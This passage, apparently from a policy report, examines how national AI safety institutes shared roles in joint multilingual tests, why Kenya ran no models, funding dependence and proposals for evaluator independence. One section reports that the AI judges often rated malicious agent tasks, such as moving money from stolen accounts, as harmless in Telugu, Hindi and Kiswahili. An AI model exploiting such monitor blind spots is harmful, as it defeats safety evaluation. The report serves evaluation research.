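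Kenya wrote ten tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud, and the tools for them. These were about an eighth of the fraud tasks and the only tasks the report describes as written for the exercise. The rest came from existing benchmarks. Singapore ran the tests on its own platform, Moonshot, wrote the marking guide and led the analysis. Kenya added tasks on risks its staff thought important, but it didn't choose the models or the overall scoring rules.

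Having one institute run everything makes differences between languages easier to interpret, because the settings are the same. But France and South Korea ran their own variations. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the design without leading, only Kenya's had no recorded model runs.

Adan and colleagues also found no documented right for Kenya to repeat either test. Kenya didn't need one for the February language test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and that the prompts are on Moonshot for anyone to use. Kenya's institute could download everything and rerun the test if it had suitable computers, though the public record doesn't show that it has any. The July test is harder to repeat because one of its two agents was a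 closed model and the report doesn't name either agent.

### Whether national wealth explains the pattern

Kenya is the only member of the network that isn't a high-income country, but poverty may not explain its role. There is no record of Canada, a high-income member, running a model in any joint test, although its staff translated and marked answers in Cantonese and Farsi and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. The table shows which members ran models.

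| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | No record | Didn't take part |
| Australia | Role not documented | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Role not documented | Yes | No record |
| France | Role not documented | No record | Yes |
| South Korea | Role not documented | No record | Yes |
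| EU AI Office | Role not documented | No record | Yes |
| Canada | Role not documented | No record | No record |
| Kenya | Role not documented | No record | No record |

Adan and colleagues conclude that national income alone doesn't explain the division. Canada's case shows that being rich doesn't guarantee a country a part in running the models, and in February five of the six institutes with no recorded runs were from high-income members. But all eight institutes that ran models were also from high-income members. The network has only one poorer country, so the records can't show how much income matters.

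Kenya may also have had less choice than Canada about taking the same role. Canada may have chosen to specialise in translation and analysis, and its institute could probably arrange to run a similar test at home. Kenya may have chosen its role too, but Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. The reports don't record how the members agreed on who would do what.

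The data are also sparse. Adan and colleagues coded 29 records, one for each institute in each test it could have joined, but only 22 contain any information. Seven of the pilot's ten records are blank because its report names only the three leaders. Official sources also sometimes disagree. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan among the leaders of the July test, whereas Adan and colleagues code Japan as a contributor that ran no models. If the page is right, Japan is an exception to their finding that the institutes that led each test also ran the models.

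The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in July, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but there is no record that it helped design them. The AI Office could presumably use that experience in its own evaluations of models, so running a test that others designed may be more useful to an institute than writing tasks for one.

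### Unreliable scoring in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili

In July, one of the AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In most categories the disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The second judge supports only English, according to its developer.

When the judges erred, they were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account. Human reviewers recognised this as malicious, but the judges treated it as harmless. A developer that relied on such a judge could easily overestimate how safe its agent was in Kiswahili.

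Adan and colleagues point out that the scoring worked worst in the languages of people who had the least control over it. India, where Telugu and Hindi are widely spoken, wasn't a member. They don't claim that the lack of control caused the errors, and the February results are a reason to be cautious about drawing that conclusion. In that test, the automated judge disagreed with humans most often in Japanese (18.9%), even though Japan helped lead the exercise. Telugu had the second-highest rate, at 15.0%.

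Technical causes probably explain much of the problem. Models learn from far less text in some languages, and the testers sometimes translated a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. Each language had only 156 tasks, with one run per model, so small differences mean little. Still, Kiswahili speakers who controlled the scoring could have tried the judge on a few dozen answers first and replaced it if it failed.

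### Whether dependence discourages criticism

Whittaker (2021) argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that recent advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control. Researchers need the companies' help to study such systems, which gives the companies influence over what gets studied and puts critics in a dangerous position. Whittaker compares this to the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. Whittaker also accuses technology companies of funding "their weakest critics". If so, a company could face mostly mild criticism without censoring anyone.

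Adan and colleagues apply this argument to evaluators who rely on free credits, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about outside assessors. Both accounts of the incentives are plausible, but neither measures how evaluators respond.

The strongest measurements come from other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research that found studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as those with no industry funding.

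Social media research is a closer comparison, because platforms control the data much as AI developers control their models. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals. It found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, through funding, employment or joint work, but readers could identify such ties from only 20% of the articles. Ties were especially common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. Whittaker's argument predicts this pattern, because research on users' mistakes directs attention away from the product.

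Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't show that company money caused the difference. Researchers who already prefer experiments on users may be the ones who want to work with platforms. A tie could also be as slight as one paper written with a Microsoft employee four years earlier.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers with no funding. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. Companies clearly influence the field, but citation counts can't show that the findings were biased in their favour.

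Uhura is evidence against the strongest version of Whittaker's argument. It had OpenAI funding and OpenAI co-authors, yet it reported that GPT-4 got 24.6% of the science questions right in Hausa, about the score expected from guessing. METR and Apollo have also criticised companies whose access they need. But OpenAI also had reasons to welcome Uhura's results. Its newest model came first on both tests, and a company that wants customers in Africa benefits from knowing where its models fail.

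Dependence therefore seems more likely to affect which questions researchers ask than whether they publish a bad score. Published criticism can't settle this, because it leaves out the studies that nobody started. A better test would compare the topics of researchers who received company credits with those of similar applicants who didn't, but the companies don't publish a list of either group.

### What would give evaluators more control

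Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part, including its scoring. At the $1.75 a run estimated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, running all 156 tasks in Kiswahili would cost only about $273. Singapore could still run the main test under uniform settings while Kenya repeated the Kiswahili part. Repeating it would also address a weakness the testers acknowledge, that the reported results come from a single run.

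Giving everyone a part to lead is harder. The July test had only three subjects for nine participants, and splitting it further would make the results harder to compare. Members could take turns across several tests instead, with Kenya leading on fraud one year and Canada on another subject the next.

The proposal would also give participants the right to publish separately and to keep using the tasks and tools they helped build. This would cost almost nothing and matters most when a test includes a closed model that participants can't download. A participant could then publish a finding that the leaders thought unimportant.

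Adan and colleagues want developers to grant renewable access that lasts several years and includes a model's internals where a test requires it. None of the credit programmes behind the twelve projects renews automatically. The IrokoBench team had to combine five short-term sources of support, which must have taken time away from research. Longer awards would let a team test each new model as it came out and notice, for example, that an update had made answers in Yoruba worse.

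But a five-year award that the company can cancel at any time still leaves the team dependent. A written promise not to end access because of what the team publishes matters more than the award's length. Signatories to the EU's code have already made this promise to the evaluators they accept, so a Kenyan team could benefit if the companies opened applications.

Governments and foundations could make evaluators most independent by funding permanent institutions with their own computers. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, and its main documented need is dedicated computing power. Adan and colleagues treat foundation money as the evaluator's own while a grant lasts. That is reasonable for a single study, but an evaluator would be safer with two or three funders than one, because foundations have their own priorities and may not renew a grant. Sunbird's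 work, for example, depends on a renewal.

Even a well-equipped institute in Nairobi would need a developer's permission to test a closed model before release. None of the twelve projects had that access, so their findings came too late to affect release decisions. Developers could start by inviting one African team to test a model on fraud in Kiswahili before launch. Kenya's institute has already written the first ten tasks.
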